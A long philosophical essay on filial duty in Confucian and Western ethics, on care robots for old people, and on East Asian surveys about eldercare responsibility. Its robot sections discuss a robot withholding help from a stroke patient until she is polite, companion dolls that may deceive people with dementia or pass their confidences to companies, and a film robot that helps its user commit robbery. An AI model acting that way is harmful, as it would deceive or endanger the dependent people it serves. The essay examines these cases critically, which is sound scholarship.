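The modern theory called Confucian role ethics is mainly the work of two American scholars of Chinese thought, Roger Ames, in a 2011 book of that name, and Henry Rosemont, in *Against Individualism* (2015). They are more interested in what a person is than in who may disobey whom. In *Confucian Role Ethics*, Rosemont (2011) aims to contrast a presupposition behind nearly all Western ethical theories with the one behind Confucianism, not the theories themselves. He argues against the idea of people as separate, autonomous, rational and often self-interested agents, as he and Ames describe it in their 2016 collection of the same title.

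Their alternative is that people are "the sum of the roles we live", a phrase Zhu, Williams and Wen quote in *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots* (2021). In their view, a woman is this mother's daughter, this man's wife and these children's teacher. She does not exist as an individual before she takes on these roles, and she has no self apart from them. Conduct is good if it helps people grow in their roles and relationships and bad if it does the opposite, so nobody can become good alone.

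It's hard to deny that relationships form people. Others raise us and teach us to speak, and a woman talks differently to her mother than to a stranger. But it doesn't follow that people consist of relationships, because a thing need not consist of what formed it.

Old age is a difficult case for role ethics. The widow is no longer a wife, has presumably stopped work, and may have outlived many of her friends. If a person is the sum of her roles, there seems to be less of her than there was at 50, and less again if dementia stops her from acting as a mother. Ames and Rosemont could reply by citing *Analects* 2.5, where a son's service to his parents continues through burial and sacrifice. If a parent's role survives her death, it can also survive her dementia, and her children can keep doing their part. This reply is attractive, but it makes her standing depend on whether they do. A woman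 with dementia and no family matters just as much, and the simplest explanation is that she matters apart from her roles.

### Virtue and outside standards

Many scholars read the same texts as virtue ethics, which starts from good character traits such as benevolence and honesty. On this reading, people learn and exercise the virtues, including filial piety, in the family. Stephen Angle, a leading defender of this approach, explains his main worry about role ethics in a blog post, *Role Ethics and Criticism*. He imagines a "simple role ethics" under which people need only be like others in the same role. If most sons in the widow's street never visited their mothers, simple role ethics would give no grounds for criticising her son. Confucius can't have held this view, because in 2.7 he criticises what everyone around him calls filial piety.

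Ames and Rosemont don't hold it either, since their standard is growth in the relationship. But someone has to judge what counts as growth. A mother and daughter might be happy with an arrangement where the daughter never marries or leaves home, and both might call that closeness. *The Role Dilemma in Early Confucianism* argues that role ethics collapses into virtue ethics if the standard for judging roles comes from outside them, but becomes relativist and condones oppressive institutions if the standard comes from inside, from *li*.

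According to Zhu and colleagues, the political theorist Daniel Bell accepts an outside standard. He thinks people should fulfil their role obligations as long as these don't violate more basic principles, such as human rights. In his view, roles limit what people ought to do but don't determine it, because the duties attached to a role change over time and conflict with those of other roles. Peimin Ni, defending Ames and Rosemont, answers that they never meant to derive duties from a general role such as "wife", and that they look at how particular people live their roles together. This avoids the old doctrine that a woman obeys her father, then her husband, then her son, but it also makes the theory much less useful for working out in advance what a daughter owes.

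The dispute matters a great deal for whether role ethics is a distinct theory, but much less for whether children have duties to their parents. A virtue ethicist can also say that a good son sees his mother's frailty as a reason to visit because she is his mother. The two readings may not be rivals, since Ann Pang-White proposes a feminist virtue ethics based on roles in *How Would Feminist Concerns Fare*, the symposium that Angle, Mattice and colleagues published in 2023.

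### Western accounts of what grown children owe

Philosophers outside the Confucian tradition have defended similar duties on other grounds. Michael Hardimon, in *Role Obligations* (1994), ties role obligations to institutional roles. The role's function determines what the obligation requires, and the role itself gives the obligation its force. People agree to take on contractual roles, such as a job, but are born into noncontractual ones, such as daughter or citizen. Hardimon argues that noncontractual roles still bind people if they are reflectively acceptable, meaning that someone who examined the role would judge that people ought to occupy it. A son who never visits his parents therefore can't excuse himself by saying that he never agreed to the role. He would have to show that the role of son is not one people ought to occupy.

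This leaves open what the role requires. In *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?* (1979), Jane English argued that grown children owe their parents what friends owe each other. These duties depend on need, on ability and on whether the friendship continues, and they end when it does. She rejected the popular view that children must repay their parents for feeding and raising them. A man who asks his neighbour to collect his post owes her a similar favour, but children don't ask for their upbringing, and parents who give it out of love are not making a loan.

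English is right that parents are mistaken to treat raising a child as a debt to be repaid. But her account excuses the widow's son too easily. He rarely calls, so the friendship has presumably faded, and by her reasoning his neglect would then have ended his duty to his mother. A friend can let a friendship lapse without wronging anyone, but people usually judge a son more harshly for letting his relationship with his mother lapse, and English has to say that they are mistaken.

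Christina Hoff Sommers defends those harsher judgments in *Filial Morality* (1986). She argues that every society has practices that lead parents to expect certain things of their children, and that a child who ignores a legitimate expectation wrongs the parent who relied on it. This explains why the son owes his mother visits when an equally close neighbour doesn't. On her account, the duty also depends on local convention, so if parents in some country stop expecting their children to support them, the children there owe less. Evidence about what parents expect would therefore be evidence about what children owe, as long as the practice isn't unjust.

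Simon Keller's *Four Theories of Filial Duty* (2006) criticises the debt, gratitude and friendship theories and proposes a fourth, based on the special goods that parents and children can give each other and can get from almost nobody else. A nurse can provide medical care and a taxi driver can provide a lift to the shops, but only the widow's children can give her the pleasure of seeing how they have turned out or of staying part of their lives. Keller thinks children have a duty to provide these goods, within reason, because no one else can.

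Keller's account comes closest to *Analects* 2.7. Horses also need food and shelter, and anyone can supply them. His account also applies to parents as well as children, which the classical texts mostly don't. The daughter can get a share in her mother's life only from her mother, so a mother who hides every bad night is withholding something from her. This gives the mother some reason to be open, though it falls well short of a duty to report each stumble.

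Keller's theory is weaker on money and practical help, which are generic goods. If the widow can't afford a handrail, his main argument doesn't explain why her daughter should pay before a rich stranger does, but Sommers's does. The two accounts are compatible, since a family could owe some things for Keller's reason and others for Sommers's.

### Unjust, unchosen and conflicting roles

Kathleen Higgins, whose criticism Zhu and colleagues report, worries that Ames idealises the family, and that demands to conform to roles can oppress sexual minorities and anyone else who lives a role in an unusual way. Christine Swanton makes the related point about role ethics in general that a role isn't necessarily a good one. If a community approves of daughters doing all the nursing and sons inheriting the house, a theory that simply took duties from existing practice would endorse that arrangement.

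Hardimon's test rules this out, because few people who reflected on such an arrangement would judge that daughters ought to occupy that role. The test needs a standard of fairness from outside the role, as Bell said, but the complaint about injustice also relies on role obligations. When the widow's daughter says it's unfair that she does everything, she means that her brother owes their mother care too. If caring for parents were only a matter of who felt like doing it, he could answer her complaint by saying that he doesn't feel like it.

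The objection that nobody chooses to be a child is strongest against demanding versions of children's duty to their parents. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, distinguishes roles that people adopt from those based on facts about them, such as being someone's child. As Zhu and colleagues present her view, people may renounce any role that makes their duties conflict, except those that come with being a rational being. But people have many duties they never chose, such as the duty to help a child who falls into a pond as they walk past. Lack of choice does seem to limit how demanding a duty can be, which may be why a passer-by should be willing to ruin his shoes to save the child but doesn't have to sacrifice his life.

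Cruel parents are a harder case for role ethics. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus told his students that nature had given them a father, not a good father, and that they owed even a bad one a son's conduct. The story of Shun, who still longs for his parents' love at 50, has a similar moral. Most people now would disagree, and Sommers and Keller can explain why. In Sommers's terms, a parent who tried to burn his son alive has no legitimate expectations left. In Keller's, that parent and son have few special goods to exchange. A duty-based view that couldn't release such a son from his duties would be worse than one based on preferences.

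Family roles can conflict. A middle-aged woman who is a wife, a mother and a daughter may have a feverish child at home and a parent on the phone on the same evening. Korsgaard's advice to renounce a role is little use to her, because she can't simply stop being a mother or a daughter. The Confucian texts contain no fixed ranking of roles either. Mencius counts it as unfilial to neglect one's parents out of selfish attachment to one's wife and children, yet he puts Shun's marriage above his parents' claim to be told about it. He also praises Yu and Ji, who served the state so urgently that they passed their own front doors three times without going in.

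Mencius offers a method of sorts. Custom forbade men and women to touch when handing things to each other, and a questioner asks him whether a man may pull his drowning sister-in-law out of the water. Mencius answers that anyone who wouldn't is a wolf. The rule is *li*, and reaching for her is *quan*, a weighing of the circumstances. So the woman with the feverish child should weigh how ill the child is, what her mother needs and who else could go. One can fairly complain that the theory adds little, since sensible people already do this, but choosing weights for preferences takes the same kind of judgment.

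### The strong claim and the weak claim

Arguments for family duties often mix up two claims. The strong claim, which Ames and Rosemont hold, is that there is no individual apart from roles, so if a woman lost all her relationships, nobody would be left. The weak claim is that roles create duties that preferences do not. A son can owe his mother a visit even if he doesn't want to go and nobody else in the family is pressing him to. Hardimon, Sommers and Keller all accept something like the weak claim, and none of them needs the strong one. Bell and the virtue ethicists can accept the weak claim too.

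Only the weak claim matters for preference-based alignment. Suppose the widow's son owes her more than a neighbour does, even when both are equally fond of her and she likes them equally. Then a designer who knows everyone's preferences still doesn't know what the son owes her.

Even if a man were nothing but the sum of his roles, as the strong claim holds, it would take a further argument to show that he ought to live up to them. Zhu and colleagues mention the role of felon, which describes what someone has done without prescribing that he do more of it. The strong claim also makes some of the earlier points harder to state. The mother had the right to release her son from a visit she didn't want, and a son who remonstrates has to judge that his father's orders are wrong. Both seem to require a person who can step back from the relationship. Ames and Rosemont might say that such judgment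 is part of living the role well, but then the strong claim adds very little to the argument.

A defender of preferences could still argue that family roles exist because, over generations, societies with them satisfy more preferences than societies without them, and that this is why sons should visit. That may be true, but it implies that a son should act on the duty rather than on what he and his family happen to want this week, which is nearly everything the weak claim requires.

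The weak claim also doesn't determine how much the son owes, or whether his duty outweighs his mother's wish for privacy. And his duty to her doesn't automatically give other people the right to enforce it. His sister can reproach him for staying away, because she is their mother's child too and shares the work of caring for her. A paid carer would have to be more tactful, and a machine in his mother's home may have no standing to mention his absence at all.

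## Arguments about whether a machine can take part in filial care

Suppose the widow's son buys her a device that chats with her every evening, and then stops calling her. He points out that it does everything his calls did and never sounds bored. Most people would think he still owes her a call, but it is harder to explain why.

### Feeling and relationship

A common argument against machines taking part in filial care is that they have no feelings. Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, surveys the Confucian debate and counts Muyskens and colleagues among the sceptics, who doubt that a robot programmed to serve its users can form relationships that show the Confucian virtues. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, cite the same work to caution that a simulated agent, which lacks felt emotion (*qing*) and authentic human connection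 (*ren*), could disrupt the relationships Confucians care about most.

*Too Perfect to Be Like a Human?* supports the sceptics with a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. His answers are so good that people outside think he understands Chinese. On this view, producing the words "I missed you" would not bring a device any closer to missing someone.

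Of the two arguments, the one about feeling is weaker. Philosophers dispute whether machines could ever have feelings, and Earp and colleagues assume that AI systems won't be conscious in the foreseeable future. But the son's excuse would fail even if AI systems were conscious. If he paid a warm-hearted neighbour to ring his mother every evening, his mother would get real affection, but he would still have neglected her.

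The argument from relationship is that a machine phoning a mother isn't her son. No advance in technology would answer this argument, but it applies only to care that a child has to give in person. A daughter who arranges and pays for a handrail has done what she owed, even if the carpenter who fits it has never met her mother. A machine can provide care of that kind on a child's behalf, but it can't provide what Keller called special goods, such as a share in a son's life.

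*Robots Like Me* replies to the sceptics that human carers don't always truly care either, and that it may be enough for a robot to behave as if it does. This is plausible as a claim about the old person's well-being, since a distracted nurse can still be gentle, but children owe their parents more than a good result. When Confucius called the expression on a son's face the hard part of being filial, he presumably meant that the son's effort was part of what he gave. A machine makes no effort to look kind. Earp and colleagues mention a similar view of love, on which a person's attention is valuable partly because it is limited and she gives it to one person rather than another. A system that talks to thousands of people at once doesn't choose one over another in this way.

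Critics who don't start from Confucius also find machines inadequate. The ethics of care, a theory that begins from people's dependence on each other, divides good care into attention, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. *An Examination of the Ethics of Care in Robotic Nursing* (2025) compares robots with human carers on all four and finds the robots limited. Their attention and competence will probably improve, and a sensor can already detect a fall sooner than a daughter in another city. Responsibility is different, because nobody can usefully reproach a device for missing a fall. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* doubts that the ethics of care suits these machines at all, partly because its founders meant it as a starting point for theorising, not a theory ready for use. Much the same is true of Confucian role ethics, which would also need further development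 before anyone could apply it to a machine.

### Helping children do their part

Sun and Li (2025), in *The Realization and Limitations of "Filial Piety Ethics" in Robotic Caregiving*, conclude that robots should be tools that help children fulfil their duties, not replacements for children. They match three levels of robot care (shallow, deep and good) to supporting parents, pleasing them and respecting them. They also identify four problems: it is unclear who is morally responsible for the care, the emotional relationship is illusory, the old person may become an object to be managed, and robots strain traditional relations between parents and children.

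The conclusion is sensible, but the matching isn't quite right. In the *Analects*, respect is the way a child provides food and entertainment, not a further service that comes after them. Zengzi's son served the same wine and meat as Zengzi had, but Mencius still thought something was missing. A robot could therefore improve at all three levels without becoming filial. A family can still divide the work, for example by having a machine heat the dinner and the daughter phone to ask how it was.

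A very similar argument appeared two years earlier in a Chinese journal. *Realization and Limitation of Filial Piety by Robot Nursing* (2023) lists the parts of filial piety as "raising", respecting and obeying parents, and holds that robots can already basically meet all three requirements. The word "obeying" may just be a matter of translation, but the *Xunzi* and the *Classic of Filial Piety* both deny that obeying is enough. If it were, a machine could be more filial than any human child, since it can obey all day without resentment.

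Seok discusses a more general objection, held by many Confucian scholars, that "Confucian AI" is a contradiction. In *Analects* 2.12 Confucius says that a gentleman, or *junzi*, is not a vessel, meaning roughly that he isn't an implement with one fixed use. AI seems to be such an implement. But the passage doesn't rule out using AI as an implement, as long as nobody mistakes it for a *junzi*.

Seok is more hopeful than these scholars. Current chatbots typically treat users as generic and anonymous, but Seok thinks developers could train them to recognise particular roles and the duties that go with them. A device that treated the widow's daughter differently from a neighbour would be useful even if it had no virtues.

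Wheeler (2022) argues in *Confucianism and the Ethics of Social Robots in Eldercare* that existing arguments for social robots in eldercare don't justify them on Confucian grounds. Most of those arguments rely on utilitarianism, on rights or on the capabilities approach, which asks what people are able to do and be. Wheeler seems right that these arguments leave a gap, because evidence that nursing home residents are happier with a robot doesn't show that the residents' children have done what they owe their parents.

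Wheeler doesn't think Confucianism is opposed to technology, though, and outlines a three-part protocol for institutions considering robots for families who live by Confucian values. So the same robot could be right for one resident and wrong for another. What the robot replaces also matters. At three in the morning the widow would otherwise be alone, so her device isn't replacing her daughter. A Confucian who accepts her having a smoke alarm would have trouble objecting to the device at that hour.

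### Nina and her daughter

Helping a family gets more difficult when the parent is the one behaving badly. *Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People* (Draper and Sorell, 2014) reports on 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK that discussed invented cases. Some groups were made up of older people, some of informal carers such as relatives, and some of professionals. One case resembles the widow's. Louis, who is 75, falls regularly and won't let his robot alert his informal carers, who want to reprogram it to alert them.

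The paper focuses on Nina, who is 70 and had a stroke two years ago. She has recovered physically, apart from a slight facial droop, but has become irritable. She is usually polite to her friends, but she shouts at her daughter, who now dreads visiting, and two cleaners have refused to keep working for her. Her robot is programmed to withhold help when she speaks sharply, until she says please and thank you. Nina is furious and wants it reprogrammed to do what she asks, however she asks.

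All three kinds of group reacted similarly. Many participants thought Nina's stroke might have caused her rudeness and that, if so, people should tolerate it and the robot should comply. But several noticed that she was civil to her friends, and participants disagreed about what should happen if she could control herself. Some approved of the programming, because Nina would keep her cleaners and her daughter would visit more, or because they disliked rudeness even towards a machine. Others said that a robot can't suffer, and a few thought it would make an ideal target for her anger. Some objected to a robot treating a woman of 70 "as if they're a naughty child", and some feared it would mistake an urgent shout for a rude one and leave her without help.

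One participant in Birmingham said that friends might not return, but "family will come back no matter how rude you are". Draper and Sorell similarly observe that filial obligations probably bind the daughter more tightly than their jobs bind the cleaners. They also find a contradiction in the case for tolerating Nina's rudeness. Participants argued both that she couldn't help being rude and that correcting her would violate her autonomy, but rudeness she can't help isn't an exercise of autonomy.

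Draper and Sorell assume that Nina accepted the robot as part of a plan to restore her independence, so they think the norms of rehabilitation should govern it rather than whatever she wants at a given moment. Physiotherapists also make patients do things that hurt. Draper and Sorell conclude that the programming may be acceptable within such a plan, though they concede that Nina's daughter and cleaners should arguably stand up to her themselves instead of leaving that to a robot.

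Elder thinks this justification is too fragile. Correcting Nina would do little therapeutic good if she had treated her daughter badly for decades or if her short-term memory were failing. A hospice patient may have no wider society to return to. In such situations there would be no therapeutic case for the robot, although the daughter would be just as unhappy.

Elder instead starts from Nina's relationship with her daughter, which is part of what makes Nina's life go well even if she never recovers. Elder infers from David Wong's reading of Shun's secret marriage that caring for parents can include acting against their preferences to protect a child's capacity to care for them with affection. A robot that lets Nina abuse it without limit satisfies her preference, but it may entrench the habit that is driving her daughter away.

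The duty of remonstrance also rests on the idea that wrongdoing harms the parent who does it. By shouting at her daughter, Nina becomes a worse mother, perhaps even by her own standards, and a family that makes this easy for her isn't looking after her. Elder thinks people need support to act well, much as a driver depends on the roads and on how other people drive. Families and designers should therefore avoid putting an old person in situations where she is likely to behave badly. In the film *Robot & Frank*, a care robot adapts so far to the interests of a retired jewel thief that it helps him with a robbery, which estranges him further from his family.

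Elder thinks that who should object to Nina's behaviour depends on who can do so effectively without destroying trust. This will often be her daughter, but the daughter is also the target, and Confucius didn't want children to let their parents mistreat them. In that case, a robot could act as a neutral third party. It might respond to an insult with "that's not nice!", or remind Nina about her tablets and send the record to her doctor, so that her daughter doesn't have to nag. It could also give the daughter some rest, to help her keep caring for her mother and not to let her stop. Elder wants the settings to differ between families, and doesn't want robots to replace personal care unless that is necessary to protect relatives and carers from harm.

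Elder's argument accounts for Nina's case better than the therapeutic one does, because it explains why the daughter matters even if Nina won't recover. It also gives a reason for overriding a preference that doesn't depend on whose feelings are strongest. But almost anything a parent insists on can strain a relationship. A mother who refuses to move to a nursing home may exhaust her daughter, who could call this damage and ask the machine to stop it. The argument therefore needs a limit, and the best one is probably that a parent's preference can be overridden only when she wrongs someone. With that limit, the argument still applies to Nina, who wrongs her daughter by shouting at her, but it gives little support for overriding the widow, who wrongs no one by wanting to keep one harmless fall to herself.

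The texts on remonstrance also support rebuking Nina much better than they support refusing to help her. In these texts, a child should object gently and go on serving. A daughter who withheld a glass of water until her mother said please would be doing something quite different, and to someone who depends on her. Elder allows for a robot that responds only to polite requests, but a robot that brought the water and then objected to the shouting would fit the sources better. It would also remove the participants' worry about urgent shouts. Whether either robot would make Nina kinder to her daughter is an empirical question. She might learn to be polite to the robot but still lose her temper during her daughter's Sunday visits.

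### Duties for the machine itself

A robot that rebukes Nina seems to be acting in a role, and some philosophers think robots could have role obligations of their own. Seok reports that Kim and Strudler think it is better to assign robots role obligations than rights, because rights set machines and people against each other, while roles encourage them to cooperate as a team. Few families would want a care agent to have rights against the grandmother it looks after, so in eldercare it is easy to accept that robots should not be given rights. It is less clear what it means for a machine to have an obligation.

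Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019), in *Confucian Robot Ethics*, propose that designers base a robot's conduct on the responsibilities of its role, and also ask what kind of person its user is becoming. They draw on three principles from the philosopher JeeLoo Liu:

1. A robot must first of all fulfil its assigned role.
2. It should not act in ways that would cause people the highest displeasure when it has other options.
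3. It must help people to improve morally, unless this conflicts with the first two principles, and it must refuse to help with immoral projects.

Withholding help might improve Nina, but it infuriates her, and the second principle outranks the third. If her fury counts as the highest displeasure, the robot should help her unless correcting rudeness is part of its assigned role. The widow's case depends almost entirely on the first principle, which can't be applied until someone has specified the robot's role.

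Confucian ethics has five cardinal relationships (ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, friend and friend), and Zhu and colleagues think designers need an equivalent list for people and robots. Their suggestions include supervisor and subordinate, owner and owned, teammates, and friends. A product team could choose among these without noticing, yet the choice affects what the device should do, because a friend has a duty to remonstrate. If the widow's device is her friend, perhaps it should urge her to tell her daughter about the fall, but it should probably keep quiet if it is only her property.

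They have also tested role-based language. When someone asks a robot instructor to help with cheating, it can reply "Wouldn't that be cheating?" or mention its role by asking "Would a good instructor do that?" In preliminary results, people thought the robot fulfilled its role better when it mentioned the role. But the researchers found no sign that this made people more mindful or self-reflective, the effect a Confucian would care about most. They suspected that their early studies had paid too little attention to culture and change over time.

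Earp and colleagues deny that current AI systems can recognise other people's rights and duties or act on them, rather than merely simulate such recognition. If that is right, a machine's "obligation" is shorthand for what its maker, its seller and the family who installed it ought to make it do. This reading still gives designers what they need, and it means that someone can answer the complaint when the device fails. On this view, the device has no standing to reproach the absent son, but it could pass on a message from his mother if she asked it to.

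### Which family norms carry over

Earp and colleagues ask which expectations people bring from human relationships to machines. Their model has four functions a relationship may serve. Care means helping someone in need without expecting anything specific in return. Transaction means exchanging benefits and keeping track of them. Hierarchy coordinates people with unequal authority, and mating covers sexual partnership and having children. People expect strong care and some hierarchy between a parent and a young child, and mostly transaction and hierarchy between a boss and an employee. In a US sample, these patterns predicted moral judgments better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. The model describes what people expect of each other without endorsing it, so it can't show what a daughter owes her parents.

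Only some of these expectations fit a machine that plays a grandchild. The machine can meet some of an old woman's practical needs, in some respects perhaps better than a person, since it doesn't get tired or want anything in return. But a grandmother and grandchild normally care for each other, and if the machine has no welfare, nothing she does can benefit it. Hierarchy is a doubtful fit too. Earp and colleagues find it unclear whether an AI system could ever have legitimate authority over a human being, which is another reason for unease about Nina's robot.

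A machine also brings a third party into the home, the company that provides it. Earp and colleagues compare this with parents who hire a nanny. The nanny works for pay but may grow fond of the child, and if she has to leave, the parents will try to prepare the child because they care about the child for its own sake. An AI company has no such built-in concern for the user. The company behind the companion app Replika changed users' relationships with it through an update that stopped it from returning their sexual advances. A grandmother could find that her machine grandchild has a new personality, or that it no longer answers because the company has closed. Running the model on the family's own computer would reduce this risk, but someone in the family would have to maintain it.

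### Whether a machine grandchild deceives

Sun and Li call the emotional relationship between people and robots illusory, and the 2023 Chinese article lists "false communication" among its practical problems. A doll that sings to an old woman in a child's voice and greets her when she gets home seems a clear example.

One reply to the charge of deception is that nobody is deceived. Earp and colleagues distinguish people who believe that a machine has feelings from people who act as though it does, in a kind of immersive fiction. A woman who tucks in her doll knowing it is a doll is no more deceived than someone who cries at a play. *Robots Like Me* adds that the supposed deception doesn't seem to affect the people concerned much.

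This works while she knows what the doll is. But dementia can lead her to believe the pretence even if the doll stays the same, so a family's consent when it buys the doll doesn't settle the matter permanently. Her contentment isn't a complete answer either, because deceived people are often content.

The illusion that a relative is present is not always wrong. Elder describes a system that engineers built with the daughter of a man who had dementia. When he went near the door of his flat at night, the system played a recording of her voice encouraging him to go back to bed, and if he left anyway, it alerted the staff. He may have thought she was there, but she had recorded the words and meant them, and the system let her look after him while she slept. A device that made up new sentences in her voice would be much harder to defend, because he would trust the words as hers when she had never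 said them.

For a woman without dementia, the more serious deception may be about who hears what she tells the doll, rather than whether it has feelings. People confide in grandchildren partly because grandchildren don't report what they hear to institutions. A machine that plays a grandchild invites the same confidences, and a company or a welfare office may receive some of them. She can know that the doll feels nothing and still forget who is listening. Consent to recording helps, but she gives it once, to an institution, and then spends every evening talking to something that looks like a child. It would be more honest for the doll to remind her, in its child's voice, that it passes certain things on, though this would spoil the fiction a little.

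### Whether less work means less duty

*Too Perfect to Be Like a Human?* warns that emotional AI may reduce relatives' sense of responsibility for their elders. This worry also appears outside Confucian settings. In *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, relatives gave moral obligation as their main reason for not wanting a robot. One daughter explained that parents had looked after their children when they were small. Some participants described robot care as shirking responsibility, or even as throwing one's parents away.

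But a machine often doesn't take the place of a visit. *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* studies only children who live in a different country from their parents and are considering monitoring and robots to supplement the care they give. These children can't drop in and have no sibling to send. Elder's point about respite applies to children who live nearby. A daughter who sleeps through the night may be kinder the next morning, and without rest she may eventually stop coming. In *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work*, Voinea and Wangmo want designers to build robots that strengthen carers' skills and moral virtues. By that test, a machine that helped a daughter notice how her father was changing would be better than one that only assured her he was fine.

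Whether machines weaken a child's sense of duty is a factual question, and the answer probably varies between families. Their effect on the duty itself depends on where that duty comes from. Keller's account implies that machines mostly don't weaken it. If a machine does the shopping, the children have less shopping to do, but their mother can still get their company only from them.

Sommers ties children's duties to what their parents legitimately expect, so the danger is more serious on her account. If a generation of parents learned to expect a doll instead of a phone call, their children would come to owe them less, without anyone having decided that this was good. The widow's son could help bring this about just by never ringing, so that she stopped expecting him to. A device that always kept her pleasantly occupied would make this easier for him. It would be a little harder if the device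 sometimes asked her whether she would like to ring him.

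## Surveys of who people in East Asia think should care for the old

If children's duties depend partly on what parents expect, as Sommers thinks, it matters what people in East Asia now believe children should do. The survey questions explain much of the apparent conflict between the best-known results. Koreans appear to have given up on filial duty in less than twenty years, while younger Chinese people are more likely than older ones to say that children should care for the old.

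### What Koreans stopped believing

The Korea Welfare Panel is a yearly survey that the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs began in 2006. According to Kim (2026), in *The Mother Should Stay Home to Care for the Child*, its interviewers add questions about attitudes to welfare every three years, and they surveyed 7,300 households in the first half of 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Who Should Care for Aging Parents?* reports that in 2007, 52.6% agreed that supporting parents was the children's responsibility and 24.3% disagreed. In 2025, 20.63% agreed, 47.59% disagreed and 31.78% took neither side. More people disagreed than agreed for the first time in 2013. Low-income households agreed about as often as the rest, so the change isn't confined to people who can afford to buy care.

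But the statement put to respondents was that supporting parents is *solely* the children's responsibility. A woman who cooks for her father every day but thinks the state should pay for his nurse should disagree with it, and so should a man who thinks he owes his father nothing. The 47.59% who disagreed include people of both sorts, and the item doesn't show how many there are of each.

The Korean Social Survey is an official survey of about 20,000 households. Gurín and Brandt (2024), in *Intergenerational solidarity in a developing welfare state*, translate its question on eldercare as "Who do you think should be held responsible for the support of elderly parents?" The Korean word for support, *buyang*, covers both money and practical care. Respondents choose between the parents themselves; the family; the government and society; or shared responsibility among family, government and society.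 In 2002, 70% chose the family and 18% chose shared responsibility. By 2018, fewer than 27% chose the family, and shared responsibility had largely taken its place.

Kim (2026), in *중장년층 "부모 부양은 함께, 가사는 공평하게"…10년 새 달라진 인식*, reports on Koreans aged 40 to 64, the likely age of the widow's children. The share who said the family alone should care for the old fell from 29.8% in 2014 to 16.7% in 2024, while the share who chose family, government and society together rose from 49.0% to 65.0%. The combined share for the two answers rose from 78.8% to 81.7%, so slightly more people than before gave the family at least some of the responsibility.

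The answer "together" is vague. One person who chooses it may want the daughter to do nearly everything with a little help from the council, and another may want the reverse. But choosing it is very different from thinking that children owe their parents nothing.

The timing also suggests that people weren't just changing their minds about morality. Gurín and Brandt found the sharpest fall between 2006 and 2008, and Korea introduced long-term care insurance and a new old-age pension in 2008. They say they can't tell from their data whether the policies caused the change. But it would be surprising if, in two years, so many Koreans had revised their view of what a daughter owes her parents. When people say who should be responsible, they probably think partly about who is available to help. Once the state starts paying for care, "the family" stops being the obvious answer, even for a daughter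 who feels as bound to her mother as before. Gurín and Brandt also found that children's actual support hadn't declined as the norm had.

Expectations about money may be changing more. Among Koreans aged 40 to 64, 61% now see the national pension as their main provision for old age, up from 51.7% a decade earlier (Jun, 2026, *Middle-aged Koreans largely look to national pension for post-retirement safety net*). If this next generation of old parents doesn't expect financial support from their children, Sommers would say that the children owe them less money, though a pension doesn't replace visits.

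### Why China looks different

Interviewers for the China General Social Survey ask who should have the primary responsibility for eldercare: the government, the offspring, the old people themselves, or all three sharing it. *The transition of eldercare responsibility and traditional filial piety concepts* combines answers from five rounds between 2010 and 2017. More than half of the respondents chose offspring, and more than 30% chose shared responsibility.

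Wang, Zhang and Peng (2021), in *Cognitive Differences and Influencing Factors of Chinese People's Old-Age Care Responsibility*, looked at the 2017 round alone and found a slightly lower figure for offspring, 47.1%. They dropped about five-sixths of the 12,582 people surveyed because of missing answers, and only 3.9% of the 2,072 who remained were born after 1979. They also give a fuller version of the question, which is about "the elderly with offspring", so respondents didn't have to consider childless people, for whom the government is a much more natural answer.

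| Who should be responsible | Korea, ages 40–64, 2014 | Korea, ages 40–64, 2024 | China, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family (Korea) or offspring (China) | 29.8% | 16.7% | 47.1% |
| Shared with government | 49.0% | 65.0% | 30.6% |
| Old people themselves | 16.7% | 13.4% | 7.7% |

The gap between the countries is probably real, but differences in question wording exaggerate it. Someone who thinks children should come first and the state should help can choose "offspring" in China, because the question is about primary responsibility. In the Korea Welfare Panel, the same person would have to disagree that children are solely responsible, and would therefore count as an opponent of filial duty instead of a supporter.

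Agreement is even higher when the question is cruder. In an undated survey in Singapore by Japan's Institute of Statistical Mathematics, 82.7% of respondents said that children should help their old parents, and 14.1% chose the only other option, that parents should take care of themselves. Most of the Koreans who reject sole responsibility would presumably also have said that children should help if they had been given only these two options.

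The finding about younger Chinese people needs careful interpretation because age, survey year and birth year are tied together. Anyone aged 30 in 2010, for example, was born in about 1980. If 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds answer differently, it may be because people change as they age or because the two generations grew up under different conditions. No statistical method can separate these explanations without extra assumptions. *The transition of eldercare responsibility* uses two models that make different assumptions. In both, older people were less likely to name offspring and more likely to name the government or themselves. In the main model, people born later were also more likely to name offspring, though this trend levelled off after about the 1970s cohorts.

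This generational effect is tiny, however. Year of birth and year of survey together explained at most 1% of the variation in answers. Rural registration mattered far more, with about twice the odds of naming offspring among people who had it. For example, doubling the odds would raise a share of 40% to 57%.

The same paper reports that filial piety is weakening among the young, which seems to conflict with their readiness to name children as caregivers. The evidence is even weaker here. It comes from 7,085 people who rated seven statements from 1 to 7 in 2006 or 2017, and the average total hardly changed, from 37.46 to 37.86 out of 49. The effect of birth year also disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

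The total is hard to interpret anyway, because the seven statements cover different kinds of duty. Some concern gratitude to parents and making their old age comfortable, while three concern the father's authority, having a male heir, and putting parents' opinions above one's own aspirations. A man who gives 3 to each of those three and 7 to the other four scores 37, close to the national average. A man who gives 7 to the three and 4 to the others also scores 37, but the two would treat an ageing mother very differently.

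### Disagreement within Japan and Taiwan

Researchers studying Japan and Taiwan have tried to avoid this problem with latent class analysis, which groups people by their pattern of answers to several questions. *Moral beliefs about filial support, work and gender in Japan* applies it to 8,636 respondents in the Japanese Generations and Gender Survey and finds three distinct ideals, one of which combines strong family responsibility with patriarchal views. *Conflicting views on elder care responsibility in Japan* uses a 2006 national survey to examine how beliefs about devotion to parents, family membership and gender overlap and conflict.

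In *Dilemmas of an Aging Society*, Lin and Yi used the same method on 2011 data from Taiwan to sort attitudes toward how adult children and the state should divide care for old people and for children. So a single account of what "the Japanese" or "the Taiwanese" think about eldercare may describe hardly anyone. A son who says the family should look after his mother may mean that he should, or that his wife should.

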